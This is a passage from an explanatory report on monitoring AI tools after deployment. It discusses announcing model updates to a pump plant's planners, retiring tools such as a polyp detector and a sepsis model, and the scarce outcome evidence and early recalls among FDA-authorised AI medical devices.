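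Before an update goes live, the plant should send planners a short notice with the date, the reason for the change, and the types of fault on which the new version does better or worse. One or two examples of real pumps on which the old and new versions disagree would help show what has changed. The screen should also show which version is in use, and the plant should run the training cases through the new model so that planners practise with its current output.

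Sometimes the right change is to stop using the tool. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried a polyp detector for three months, found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients with it and 41.8 percent without it, and didn't keep it. Stopping is harder once a tool is part of the routine. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and three years after the release of its replacement. The pump plant can make its tool easier to retire by keeping a written procedure for planning without it and following that procedure on the unaided Mondays.

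### How seldom anyone gathers the evidence

Few organisations publish this kind of follow-up. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development, only some of which monitored tools in live use.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the evidence for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes.

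The count covers only public evidence, so the other 1,354 devices may still work. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they could have missed one that a hospital ran independently. More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, where a single scan may be too small a part of a patient's care to have a measurable effect on survival. Even so, a hospital that buys one of these devices will rarely find a published trial showing that the device helps patients, and the hospital's own monitoring may be its only evidence.

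Monitoring should start on the first day of use. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the devices were new, which raises that share, but a plant or hospital that waits for its first annual review could miss the period when faults are often discovered.
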